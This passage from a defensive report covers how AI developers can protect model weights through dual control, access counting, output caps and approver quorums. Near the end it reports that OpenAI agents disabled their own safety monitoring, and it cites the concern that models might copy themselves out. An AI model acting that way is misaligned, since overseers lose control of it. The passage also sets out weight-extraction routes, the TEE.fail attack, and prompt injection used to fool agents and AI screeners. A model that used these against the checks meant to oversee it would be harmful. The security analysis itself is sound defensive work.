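IANA went ahead, with the approval of ICANN's board. Four officers wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to different ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area. On April 23, seven people in protective clothing held the ceremony. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes how the officers followed remotely on a livestream, where they could see whether their bags were still intact. The staff signed enough keys to cover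 nine months instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

The HSM still received the usual number of cards, but for some weeks ICANN's own employees held everything needed to activate it. The seals could only have revealed a secret ceremony after it happened. Myasoedov's objection was therefore sound, though IANA's choice was probably still right given the July deadline. An AI developer whose approvers are unreachable can more easily wait, since a late export rarely breaks anything.

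### Certificates and software updates

Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, must also use dual control. Under the Baseline Requirements set by the CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, only staff in trusted roles may back up, store or recover an authority's private key, and they must do so under at least dual control in a physically secured place. When an authority creates a root key, it must follow a script and either have an auditor witness the event or record it on video. Issuing a certificate with the root key, however, requires only that one authorized person deliberately give the command. Dual control therefore covers handling the key but not each use of it. A developer could similarly require two people to copy model weights but let the model answer customers' prompts without anyone's approval.

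Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, set up its root of trust in 2021 with five keyholders. At least three had to sign the file that lists its trusted keys. Each had a complete key on a hardware token, so no key had to be reassembled from parts. Users' software counts the signatures, following the rules of The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, so an attacker who takes over Sigstore's servers still can't replace the root. To change the keyholders, a quorum of the old group and a quorum of the new one must both sign.

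The Sigstore design would let a developer prove that a model file is genuine, and servers could refuse to load weights that lack three signatures. It would not keep the weights secret, because a thief can read a file without checking who signed it.

### A signing key outside its protection

In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of the company's signing keys to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organizations. They took about 60,000 messages from one of these, the US State Department. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign logins to consumer accounts, but a software flaw made its signatures valid for business email too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated in 2024, found that Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and had no automatic system to replace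 them.

Microsoft first said in September 2023 that a crash in 2021 had probably left the key in a *crash dump*, a copy of a computer's memory that engineers use to find faults. It said staff had then moved the dump from an isolated network to an ordinary corporate one, where the hackers had taken over an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft added that it had never found a dump containing the key. The review board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

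The crash dump is therefore only a theory, but if it is right, nobody asked to export the key, so approvers would have had no request to refuse. The same could happen to weights, because a server that crashes while running a model may write part of them to disk. Microsoft's key is also more like weights than the DNSSEC root key is, because Microsoft's systems used it constantly. By April 2025 Microsoft had moved the service that signs consumer logins onto machines that keep their memory encrypted.

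### Where the quorum stops for weights

An HSM suits a signing key because the key is small and its signatures do not reveal it, even to someone who has collected all of them. Model weights are large, and the chips that run the model, called accelerators, must hold them in memory. A conventional model uses all its weights for every token it produces, and even an HSM that could decrypt a gigabyte per second would take nearly 17 minutes to decrypt the example model's weights once.

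A developer can therefore put the decryption key under a quorum, but not the decrypted weights. Once the approvers agree, a server receives the key, decrypts the files and loads the weights. Anyone who controls the server may then be able to read the weights for as long as the model runs, which could be months. Requiring approval again at every restart would not help much, because a fleet of 1,000 servers that each reload the model once a week would generate about 143 requests a day, far too many for the approvers to examine carefully. A developer would do better to release the key automatically to known servers and require a quorum only for new copies and exports.

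In 2024, RAND called for HSM-like devices that would close this gap by holding the weights and offering only an interface for running the model. Such a device would need enough memory and computing power to run a frontier model, which makes it closer to a sealed data-center rack than to the small appliance that IANA keeps in a safe.

The nearest product on the market is confidential computing, hardware that protects data while a computer is using it. The processor isolates a program from the machine's administrators and encrypts its memory. It also produces an *attestation*, a signed statement of which hardware and software are running. A key server can check the attestation and release the key that decrypts the weights only to an approved program. The two-person rule then applies to the list of approved programs, so two people must agree before a new version can receive the key. A lone administrator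 who logs in to the machine cannot read the weights. If an approved program has a function that returns weights, the hardware will protect that function too, so the approvers have to understand the code.

Nvidia brought confidential computing to AI accelerators with the H100, which it announced in 2022. The H100 encrypts data on its way to the processor but leaves the memory in its own package unencrypted, relying on access controls and the difficulty of tapping that memory. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the example model would need at least 13, and the weights and results passing between them would also need protection. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added encryption on those links. In January 2026 the company announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system would extend confidential computing across a full rack of 72 accelerators and their processors.

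These products still protect less well than an HSM against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel's system and showed that an attacker could make an unprotected Nvidia accelerator pass for a protected one. A key server would then release the decryption key as usual. Intel and AMD, whose processors were both vulnerable, do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. The products therefore protect a developer reasonably well against a remote intruder or one of its own administrators, but much less well against a partner that receives exported weights and runs them in its own building.

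## Counting and reducing the staff with direct access to weights

Requiring several people to unlock a decryption key does not restrain anyone who already controls a server holding the decrypted weights. A developer therefore has to identify everyone who can reach a copy, including the people who control such servers. The access list for the main storage system will probably leave most of them out. A more reliable method is to list every copy of the weights, then every route to each copy, and then everyone who can use each route.

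### Every copy

RAND expects developers to keep track of copies of the weights from SL2 upward, either by blocking unapproved copies or by regularly searching the network for them. SL2 also requires developers to keep weights on servers and off laptops. Some apparently did not in 2025. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group that wants US developers to be able to reach SL5, said in the talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Thiergart named no companies, so the remark does not show how common this was.

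The simplest search compares the hash of every file with the hashes of the official weights, but it finds only exact duplicates. A 4-bit version or a slightly retrained variant has a different hash. The search should therefore also look for large files and for the layer names and dimensions that model files usually contain. Engineers often split a large model into pieces of a few gigabytes, so it helps to add up file sizes by folder. Backups need a separate check, because a deleted file may survive in an older snapshot of the disk.

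The inventory should record each copy's location, version, purpose, responsible person and deletion date. Some copies will have no purpose, and deleting them is the easiest way to reduce the number of people with access. If a forgotten test copy is on a server that 200 engineers can log in to, deleting it removes up to 200 people from the count without taking away anything they need. At SL3, RAND recommends having only a few centrally managed storage locations and preventing employees from adding copies of their own.

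### Every route

Reading the files on a server's disk is the most obvious way to get the weights, but there are others. An administrator may be able to read them from the server's memory, and a programmer could change the software that runs the model to write them to a file. Someone else could restore a backup onto a different machine, duplicate the disk through the cloud provider's control panel, or pull out the drive.

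For encrypted files, the count should include everyone who can obtain both the files and the key. People who can obtain only the files belong on a separate list, because a careless change to the rules for the key could give all of them direct access at once.

Many people can also reach the weights through someone else's account. Suppose Ana can read the weights, and Ben cannot but can add people to Ana's access group. Chloe can reset Ben's password, and Dev can install software on Chloe's laptop. Each of the four could obtain the weights acting alone. To find these people, a developer can list everyone who can read a copy, add anyone who can change who has access or take over a listed person's account, and repeat the second step until it adds no new names.

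In many companies this will eventually add the whole IT help desk to the count. Recording how many steps each person needs to reach the weights lets the developer deal with the shortest chains first. A single change often removes several people. If Ben signs in with a hardware key that Chloe cannot replace on her own, neither Chloe nor Dev can reach the weights through Ben's account.

### Three different totals

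The developer should then sort the names into three groups: people with standing access, people who can request access, and people who could give it to themselves. The third group includes the administrators of accounts and access rules, anyone who can change the code that reads the weights, and staff of cloud providers and data centers. Contractors should be counted too. If a cloud provider will not say how many of its staff could reach the machines, the developer should record the number as "unknown," not zero. At SL3, RAND does not allow any third-party service to access the weights.

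The totals for a hypothetical developer might look like this.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Have standing access | 8 |
| Can request access | 45 |
| Could give it to themselves: administrators of accounts and access rules | 14 |
| Could give it to themselves: programmers who can change the code that reads the weights | 60 |
| Could give it to themselves: cloud and data-center staff | 20 |

The three totals, 8, 45 and 94, differ so much because they have different causes. Managers choose the 8 people with standing access, and a policy defines the 45 who may request access. Nobody chose the 94, who can reach the weights because of how the company set up its computers and software. The developer could truthfully announce that only 8 people have standing access, and could cut that number to zero by making all 8 request it, without reducing the 94.

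The rows add up to 147, but some people appear twice. If 25 of the programmers can also request access and two of the administrators also have standing access, the total is 120 people. The developer should count people rather than accounts, since one engineer may have three accounts and a whole team may share one.

Requiring a second person to approve every change to the code, as RAND does at SL3, would take all 60 programmers out of the third group. The 25 of them who can request access would stay in the second group, so the total would fall from 120 to 85. The programmers could still do their jobs, although their changes would take longer. Anyone who can switch off the approval requirement, or edit the files on the server directly, would stay in the third group.

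The developer can check the result against access logs. If the logs show that someone who is not on any list has read the weights in the past three months, the developer has missed a route to the weights. Anyone on the list of standing access who has not read them in that time probably does not need that access.

### Service accounts and AI agents

Programs read weights far more often than people do. Each program uses a *service account*, which belongs to software instead of a person. RAND wants security teams to track devices, services and processes as well as individuals. For each service account, the developer should also list the people who can use its credentials or change the program that runs under it. If thirty engineers can edit a nightly backup script, for example, all of them can read whatever the script's account can read.

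AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with tools such as a command line, need the same treatment. An agent often runs under an engineer's account, with all of that engineer's access. If a coworker approves two hours of access for the engineer, the agent may get those two hours too. Agents may also follow instructions hidden in the bug reports, emails and web pages they read, so an outsider without an account can sometimes act through an agent. The number of agents running can change by the minute, so it is more useful to count the types of agent and record what each type can access.

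Thiergart argues that developers should treat models as a new kind of insider threat, because a model might try to copy itself out or take control of a data center. On that view, the most important agent to find is one that helps maintain the system storing its own weights.

### How many people are too many

Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer aggressively reduces how many people are authorized to access them, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND does not report how many experts took each side.

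The case for a very low number rests on the chance that at least one person with access will steal the weights or lose their account to a thief. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so per year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such event in a year is about 2 percent with 20 people, almost 10 percent with 100, and 39 percent with 500. But if the individual risk is only 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk is half a percent even with 500 people. No one knows the true figure for AI developers, so experts who seem to disagree about staffing may really disagree about the individual risk.

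The main argument against reducing access is that researchers need to examine a model to improve it, so a developer that locks most of them out will fall behind its competitors. Thiergart, who wants much stronger security than developers had in 2025, still thought that compartmentalizing information as strictly as the US government does with its secrets would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

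RAND's recommendations for SL3 fall between the two positions. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 100 run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits output. Only the first limit is in the low tens. The figures are round numbers, but setting different limits for different kinds of access makes sense, because someone who can extract data only slowly is much less dangerous than someone who can copy the files. RAND also points out that safer ways to work with weights would ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. If researchers can do their work without direct access, they lose little when it is removed.

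### Vetted functions

RAND describes three such arrangements. In the first, people interact with the weights only through functions that the security team has reviewed and found difficult to abuse. For ordinary use of a model, the function accepts text and returns the model's output. For further training, RAND suggests two functions that only trusted researchers would be allowed to use. One takes the input as a list of numbers and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other takes instructions for how that output should change and works backward to calculate the corresponding changes to the input.

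Reviewing such functions is harder than checking that none of them copies a file. Engineers train a model using a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its output is. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through a function that lets them define the loss however they like, even if it returns only one number at a time. For instance, they could define the "loss" as the value of the first weight, then the second, and so on.

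Even a function that only runs the model can leak weights if the model is simple enough. For example, suppose a single layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights calculates 3a + b and 2a + 5b from the inputs a and b. Entering 1 and 0 returns 3 and 2, and entering 0 and 1 returns 1 and 5, so two requests reveal all four weights. A frontier model has many layers with more complicated steps between them, so its weights cannot be read this directly, but reviewers must consider what someone could work out from millions of requests.

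### A capped output rate

The second arrangement gives researchers much more freedom. They can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave it. RAND suggests giving the server one connection that accepts code and data and another that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes per hour.

At that limit, the connection carries about 110 bytes, or nearly 900 bits, per second. RAND reasons that a researcher cannot read more than about 100 bits per second, so the connection could carry about nine times as much as one person can read.

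As an example of a total limit, RAND proposes that the data leaving each year should amount to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights. For the 1-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes. A connection running at 400 kilobytes per hour all year would stay within the limit, releasing about 3.5 gigabytes.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte and limiting the number of accounts with a quota to, for example, 50. These figures conflict with its 1 percent limit, because 50 people using their full quotas could take out 600 gigabytes in a year, 60 times the limit. RAND's separate cap of 100 people with this kind of access would allow 1,200 gigabytes, which is more than the entire model.

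How much the number of staff with access matters depends on how much of the model a thief needs. One researcher with a quota of 1 gigabyte a month would need 250 months, or about 21 years, to take the 250-gigabyte 4-bit version, while fifty working together would need five months.

| Amount a thief needs | One person at 1 GB a month | 50 people at 1 GB a month each | Any number of people under a shared limit of 10 GB a year |
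|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1,000 GB | 83 years | 20 months | 100 years |
| 4-bit version, 250 GB | 21 years | 5 months | 25 years |
| Cautious estimate, 100 GB | 8 years | 2 months | 10 years |

A 1-gigabyte quota therefore protects well against one dishonest researcher but poorly against an intruder who has taken over a whole team's accounts. AI agents make this worse if each gets its own account and quota, because one engineer could then start 50 of them.

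It is safer to set the total first and then divide it. Ten gigabytes a year shared among 50 people is 200 megabytes each, or about 17 megabytes a month. On the cautious estimate of 100 gigabytes, 1 percent is only 1 gigabyte a year for the whole group. Researchers could draw from a shared pool, since few of them will need their full share every month.

The experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to it. Both views are plausible because the effect depends on the work. A researcher who only reads the model's answers would hardly notice a cap of 400 kilobytes per hour, which allows more than 60,000 words. But a researcher who studies the model's internal signals might want lists of 10,000 numbers at two bytes each, and could receive only 20 such lists per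 hour. That researcher would have to analyze the data on the server and export only the conclusions.

A cap also works only if it covers every connection out of the server. If the server sends its error messages to a monitoring system over another connection, a thief can hide weights in them. At SL4, RAND therefore extends the limit to all continuous connections and enforces it in hardware, for instance with cables that cannot carry more data. RAND also raises its example limit to 5 percent of the weights a year, which for the 1-terabyte model is 50 gigabytes, or about 1,600 bytes per second. At four bytes per token, that allows only about 400 tokens per second. If the limit applied to a whole data center, the center could serve very few customers at once. Giving each server its own limit would let the center serve more customers, but an intruder on 20 servers could then take a different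 twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year.

### An isolated room

In RAND's third arrangement, engineers can do whatever they like with the weights, but only on a computer or network with no outside connection, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. This suits work that needs complete freedom, such as some debugging. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for research into how models work internally gives full access to the weights, so it does not qualify under either of the other arrangements.

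The room is secure only if people can carry very little out in their heads or on paper, which is a safe assumption for weights. At 4 bits each, the example model's 500 billion weights would take 500 billion characters to write down, and a person copying two per second without stopping would need almost 8,000 years. Electronics are the greater danger, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. RAND expects it to become harder to ensure that nobody is carrying a digital device. The room is also expensive and difficult to expand, so it can supplement the other two arrangements but is unlikely to replace them.

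### The NSA after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to reduce privileged access and introduce a two-person rule at the same time, and auditors later checked the results. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked for the NSA as a system administrator. On June 18 the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House Select Intelligence Committee (2013) that the NSA would require two-person control whenever a system administrator made any change. According to The Washington Times (2013), he put the number of administrators with comparable access at about 1,000, most of them contractors.

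In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, Schneier quoted a report in which Alexander said that an administrator could now access or move key information only with another administrator present. The server rooms were locked and required a team of two, but the NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix.

In August Alexander also announced that the NSA would cut its system administrators by about 90 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA to Lay Off 90% of IT System Admins* noted that the agency had already planned, before the leaks, to automate much of their work and was now speeding up that plan. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would come over several years, as the agency moved to a cloud system in which machines transferred and stored sensitive data.

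Automation of this kind can make the number of people with access look smaller than it is. If software takes over the work of 900 administrators, it also takes over their access, and anyone who can change the software could give themselves that access. An AI developer that replaces storage engineers with an automated system should count everyone who can edit the system before reporting a reduction.

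Congress later required an audit of the NSA's reforms, which the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors put the 2013 loss at about 1.5 million sensitive and classified documents. They examined seven of the agency's 40 reforms and visited four sites. The goal they checked was to reduce the number of people with *privileged access*, meaning more access than normal work requires. This was broader than Alexander's 90 percent target. The published version blacks out the staff numbers.

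Before the reform, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials had given the Director of National Intelligence's office a figure in June 2013, but it came from a manually updated spreadsheet that the agency no longer had. The auditors repeatedly asked for documents showing the number of users before and after the cut, or how many had lost access, but the NSA could not provide them.

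Between July and September 2013, the NSA removed privileged access from one group of users and made them apply by email to get it back. It did not make the remaining users reapply. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General concluded that the NSA had established how many privileged users it had, and should have started reducing the number from there. Instead, the agency reported the new count as the reduction, and the number then rose steadily.

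The same thing happened with *data transfer agents*, the staff who may move data onto removable media. They are the closest equivalent to people who can export weights. The NSA did not know how many it had, because its list had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In January 2014 it made everyone reapply, and by March it had received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of the earlier total. It declared the reduction complete, but the number of agents grew over the next 12 months. The auditors also noted that one person could be counted as both a privileged user and a transfer agent.

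The NSA did somewhat better with the two-person rule. The auditors rated the controls on data centers and machine rooms as partly in place, and found that the agency followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry. But they saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, and judged that the agency was not overseeing people and equipment inside the rooms closely enough. Unlocked racks weaken a two-person rule because two people who enter to repair one machine can reach all the others, and one of them could act while the other briefly looks away.

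The auditors accepted that the NSA had assessed its number of system administrators and removed access from people who did not need it. The total number of people with privileged access could still rise, because administrators are only some of them. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news summary, emphasized that the agency had cut the number of administrators and introduced a tiered system that took privileged access away from some users. The NSA's chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, defended the speed of the work as a response to an emergency and called the progress "a good news story." The auditors agreed that the situation had been urgent but replied that the agency should still have planned how to measure whether its reforms worked.

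An AI developer can avoid the NSA's problem with little effort. Before removing anyone's access, it should save the complete lists of copies, routes and people, along with the date and counting method, somewhere that the administrators on those lists cannot edit. It should use the same method for every later count and report additions separately from removals. Making everyone reapply is a sensible first step, but access will grow again unless permissions expire, which is why RAND wants people to renew them periodically at SL3. If the hypothetical developer cuts its total from 120 people to 85 and then adds three a month, it will be back at 120 within a year.

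## Choosing who may approve and how many must agree

Approvers do not need to read the weights to judge a request to copy or export them, so a developer can appoint approvers without giving anyone else direct access. However, each new approver is another person whom a thief could bribe, threaten or impersonate. If there are too few approvers, requests will have to wait whenever one is ill or on a plane.

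### Five approvers in numbers

Suppose five people can authorize a copy of the example model. Each has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, which here includes having an account that a thief controls, and a 20 percent chance of being unavailable when a request arrives. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so one approver's corruption or absence does not change the odds for the others.

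If any of the five can act alone, the weights are safe only if all five are honest. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. If two must agree, the weights are at risk only if at least two are corrupt. The chance that exactly one is corrupt is 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or 4.8 percent, which leaves about 0.1 percent for two or more. The same method gives the other rows.

| How many must agree | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that enough are available |
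|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 99.97% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 94.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 73.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 32.8% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.003% | 99.5% |

Requiring three approvers instead of two makes a corrupt quorum about 100 times less likely and a delay almost nine times more likely. With one request a week, a developer would lack a quorum about once every three years under a rule of two, and about three times a year under a rule of three. Most copies and exports can wait a day, so a rule of three is practical, at least for exports.

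Enlarging the group can improve both safety and availability if M also rises. A 3-of-7 rule is slightly more available than a 2-of-5 rule, and its group is about 29 times less likely to contain a corrupt quorum. IANA uses a 3-of-7 rule for the internet's root key. AWS's *Create an approval team* sets a minimum of three approvers and two approvals. With the same 20 percent absence rate, a team of that minimum size would leave about one request in ten waiting.

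A policy should also specify whether the requester counts toward the required number of people. SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for protecting software from tampering, accepts either a trusted author plus a different trusted reviewer, or two trusted reviewers. Under the same rule for weights, a requester who is also a vetted approver would need one other approver, and any other requester would need two. Without this distinction, a "two-person" rule may involve only one person the developer has vetted for the role.

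### When approvers fail together

Real approvers share managers, equipment and habits, so their failures are not independent. Suppose all five report to one manager and would approve anything that manager asked for, and the manager has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt. The chance of a corrupt quorum then doubles to 0.2 percent under a rule of two and rises about a hundredfold, to 0.1 percent, under a rule of three. Requiring a third approver now only halves the risk, and requiring a fourth or fifth would make almost no difference. The developer would gain more by choosing approvers who report to different managers.

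A fault in shared equipment can have the same effect. If all the approvers use the same model of phone, a thief who finds one flaw in it may be able to cast every vote. Administrators of a shared sign-in system are another risk, because they could reset approvers' credentials and vote in their names. AWS (2026) changed its approval service in February 2026 to prevent this, by requiring approvers to enter a six-digit code, sent by email, within ten minutes. The code offers less protection if the same administrator can read the approvers' email. An outage of the sign-in system also makes every approver unavailable at once.

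A requester with a plausible story, such as a data center that must move tonight, may also deceive three honest approvers as easily as one, especially if each can see that the others have agreed. Hiding the votes until everyone has decided removes the pressure to conform, but the approvers may still believe the story.

### Careless approvers

Even an honest approver can approve a thief's request. If an honest approver approves a bad request with probability q, and the rule requires one approval, a dishonest requester succeeds with probability q.

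At the hypothetical developer described earlier, 45 people could request access. If each has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one is. Suppose every corrupt requester makes one bad request and q is 10 percent. The chance that carelessness lets at least one of these requests through is 4.4 percent, nearly as high as the risk when any of five people could act alone. The chance that a corrupt requester happens to get a corrupt approver is less than half a percent, and stricter vetting of approvers would reduce only this smaller risk. Reducing q to 1 percent, through better training and clearer requests, would bring the risk from carelessness below half a percent as well.

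The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, but the crews at Minot were trained and certified and still skipped one check after another, so q can be high even among such people.

If each approver independently has a probability q of 10 percent of approving an improper request, and the requester cannot choose the approvers, requiring two approvals reduces the chance of success to q², or 1 percent. If the requester can try all five approvers until two agree, the chance is 8.1 percent. If only one approval is required, trying all five succeeds 41 percent of the time. The approval system should therefore assign the approvers, and a single rejection should stop the request until the security team has reviewed it.

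Random assignment also makes collusion harder. If a requester has one accomplice among five approvers, the system assigns that person only one time in five, provided it flags people who withdraw and resubmit a request. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for developers that expect attacks by the most capable states, repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating approval duties to make collusion harder.

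### Criteria for approvers

Nobody should approve their own request, whether directly, through a second account or by having a colleague file it. The request form should therefore name both the person who wants the copy and the person who submits the form.

An approver must also know enough to judge the request, as under the Air Force's rule. SLSA also requires code-review systems to show reviewers clearly what accepting a change will do. An infrastructure engineer may recognize a new data center's address but know nothing about a partner's contract, while a lawyer may know only the contract. The developer may therefore need one approver of each kind for an export, and neither should be able to approve in the other's place.

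Approvers should not report to the requester, because refusing could hurt their chances of promotion. They also should not manage the requester, because a manager who set the deadline for the requester's work has a reason to want the request approved. In a small company, almost everyone may work for the same two or three people, so the best available approver may be someone from finance or legal who has had some training.

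In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two people who carry out an operation on weights to be a *custodian*, the most heavily vetted of five classes of staff. Custodians fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, give interviews, provide references for the company to interview, and are screened again every 13 months. They also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. Thiergart and colleagues still consider private vetting inherently limited, which is one reason they require a second person.

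Requiring approval from someone in a small group limits availability, however many other approvers there are. If one of two custodians must approve each request and each is independently unavailable 20 percent of the time, neither will be available for 4 percent of requests. Adding a third custodian with the same availability reduces this to 0.8 percent.

The 20 percent figure also assumes that requests arrive during working hours. At three in the morning, five approvers in the same city are probably all asleep. Three offices eight hours apart, with two approvers each, would cover the whole day, but both approvers on duty would be available only 64 percent of the time. With three at each office, at least two would be available 90 percent of the time. That takes nine approvers, which makes 36 pairs who could conspire, compared with 10 among five approvers. Unless a developer often needs copies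 at night, it would do better to spread five or six approvers over two time zones and let some requests wait until morning, partly because tired approvers are more likely to be careless.

### Keeping the group in working order

Approvers change jobs, lose their security keys or stop reading their messages. If two of five approvers leave unnoticed, a 3-of-5 rule requires all three remaining approvers to agree, and a quorum is available only 51 percent of the time.

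The developer may then be unable to repair the group, because good systems also protect the list of approvers. According to AWS's *Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval*, an administrator's request to replace approvers or change the number required takes effect only if the existing team approves it. A team without a working quorum therefore cannot approve its own replacements. Fortanix, which sells systems for managing cryptographic keys, warns customers that they could permanently lose administrative control. It tells them to keep more approvers than the quorum needs and to remove people from approval policies before they leave the company.

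Regular tests can reveal unresponsive approvers while there is still a quorum to fix the problem. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announces test requests that show which approvers respond, and recommends running them every 90 days. A developer could also run a test whenever an approver resigns or changes jobs.

### Executives and outsiders

For a routine copy to one of the developer's own data centers, it is probably enough for at least one approver to work outside the requester's team. An export to a new partner also requires deciding whether that partner should have the model at all, which engineers usually have no authority to do. An executive should have to approve such an export, and any export of the developer's most capable model. The executive decides whether the transfer should happen, and the other approvers check that the command matches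 that decision.

Involving executives more often has drawbacks. They travel, seldom know the systems well and may let assistants use their accounts. If an executive is available half the time, requiring that person's approval on top of a 2-of-5 rule delays about half of all requests. The executive's rank may also make the other approvers careless, because few engineers will reject a transfer that the chief executive has just approved. It is safer for the executive to vote last, and only in addition to the usual approvers.

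When the chief executive makes the request, no employee is fully independent. A board member or an outside security specialist could hold one of the required votes, much as IANA relies on volunteers who work for neither ICANN nor Verisign. An outsider is harder to pressure but must learn the developer's systems or depend on its staff to explain them. Outsiders also respond more slowly, may see confidential plans, and may hesitate to refuse a company that pays them. A developer could require an outsider's vote only for requests from top executives, exports of its most capable models, and changes to the approval rule itself.

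### AI agents that make requests

If an engineer's AI agent files a request to copy the weights and the engineer approves it, the log may show two parties even though one person controlled both. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* addresses the same problem for software. When Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, proposes a change at someone's request, that person's approval does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve. An approval system for weights should likewise treat an agent and the person directing it as one party.

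To apply this rule, the system must be able to identify who is directing the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. If an agent uses an employee's account instead, an approver cannot tell whether the agent or the employee made the request.

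An agent with a separate identity can still become a *confused deputy*, which the guidance describes as a trusted agent that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. For example, if a storage team's agent is allowed to request copies, an employee from another team could send it a message that leads it to file a request, which the approvers would see under the storage team's name. The request should therefore also identify whoever gave the instruction, even if it passed through several agents.

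No standard yet settles how to record this. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for public comment on how an agent should prove that it acts on someone's behalf and how to tie its actions to a human approval. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

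### AI models as screeners and approvers

A model can check every request at any hour, comparing the destination with the list of approved data centers, looking up the file's hash and detecting when the stated reason does not fit the size of the transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy before another agent carries them out. They would let several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions but also require a human for high-stakes ones. They list sending data out of a network among the actions that may need human approval. Copying or exporting weights belongs in the high-stakes group.

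Screening requests with a model can help even if it makes the human approver less careful. Suppose the model misses 10 percent of bad requests, and a human working alone would also miss 10 percent. If they judge independently, 1 percent of bad requests get past both. If the human starts to rely on the model and misses 50 percent of the bad requests it lets through, 5 percent get past both, which is half of what the human would miss alone.

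A prepared attacker changes this calculation, because the requester writes part of what the model reads. A request can contain hidden instructions or wording the requester has tested on a copy of the same model. If the attacker can fool the model every time, only the human can catch bad requests, and a human who now misses half of them misses five times as many as one who never had the model's help. Adding more agents may not help, since wording that fools one copy of a model will often fool another.

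A model is therefore most useful if it can block a request or raise questions but cannot supply one of the required approvals. It could also run after the humans have voted, so that its verdict does not influence their votes. For simple checks, such as whether an address is on a list, ordinary software is better because the wording of a request cannot change the result.

Code review, by contrast, has moved toward requiring less human approval. In March 2026, GitHub let customers drop the human approval that automated jobs had needed before running on Copilot's changes, because waiting slowed the work (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). In September, it also let customers count Copilot's approval of a code change toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This feature is off by default, and administrators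 can restrict it to certain files.

This affects weights because some of that code reads them. The hypothetical developer required a second person to approve changes by 60 programmers, which took them off its list of people who could give themselves access. If a model's approval satisfies that requirement, any programmer who can get a harmful change past the model belongs on the list again. A developer that lets models approve code should not let them approve changes to the files that control access to the weights or run the approval system.

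SLSA is stricter about who can approve, and defines a trusted person as a human. It allows exceptions for a "trusted robot," but only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A program that copies files between two fixed locations can meet that condition. A language model might meet the condition as written, but a requester can still influence its decision through the text of the request.

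Models may also misjudge what they are allowed to do. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues does not yet include safeguards specific to models that act as insider threats. Until such safeguards exist, neither a model nor other versions of it should vote on copying or exporting its weights.

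## Approving a copy or export, from request to deletion

After choosing its approvers, a developer has to decide which operations need approval. If every operation did, the approvers would soon stop reading the requests. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommends classifying access by the damage it could do rather than protecting all access equally. For weights, the damage depends mainly on how much of the model can leave and whether the developer can undo the operation.

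### Operations and the approval each one needs

The scheme below would suit a developer with a group of five or more approvers.

| Operation | What can leave | Can the developer undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a checkpoint | Up to the whole model | It can end the access, but not recover what someone took | One approver, for a set period, on a capped or isolated system |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Very little | Yes, by discarding the result | None for each job; one approver for each researcher, two for the interface's code |
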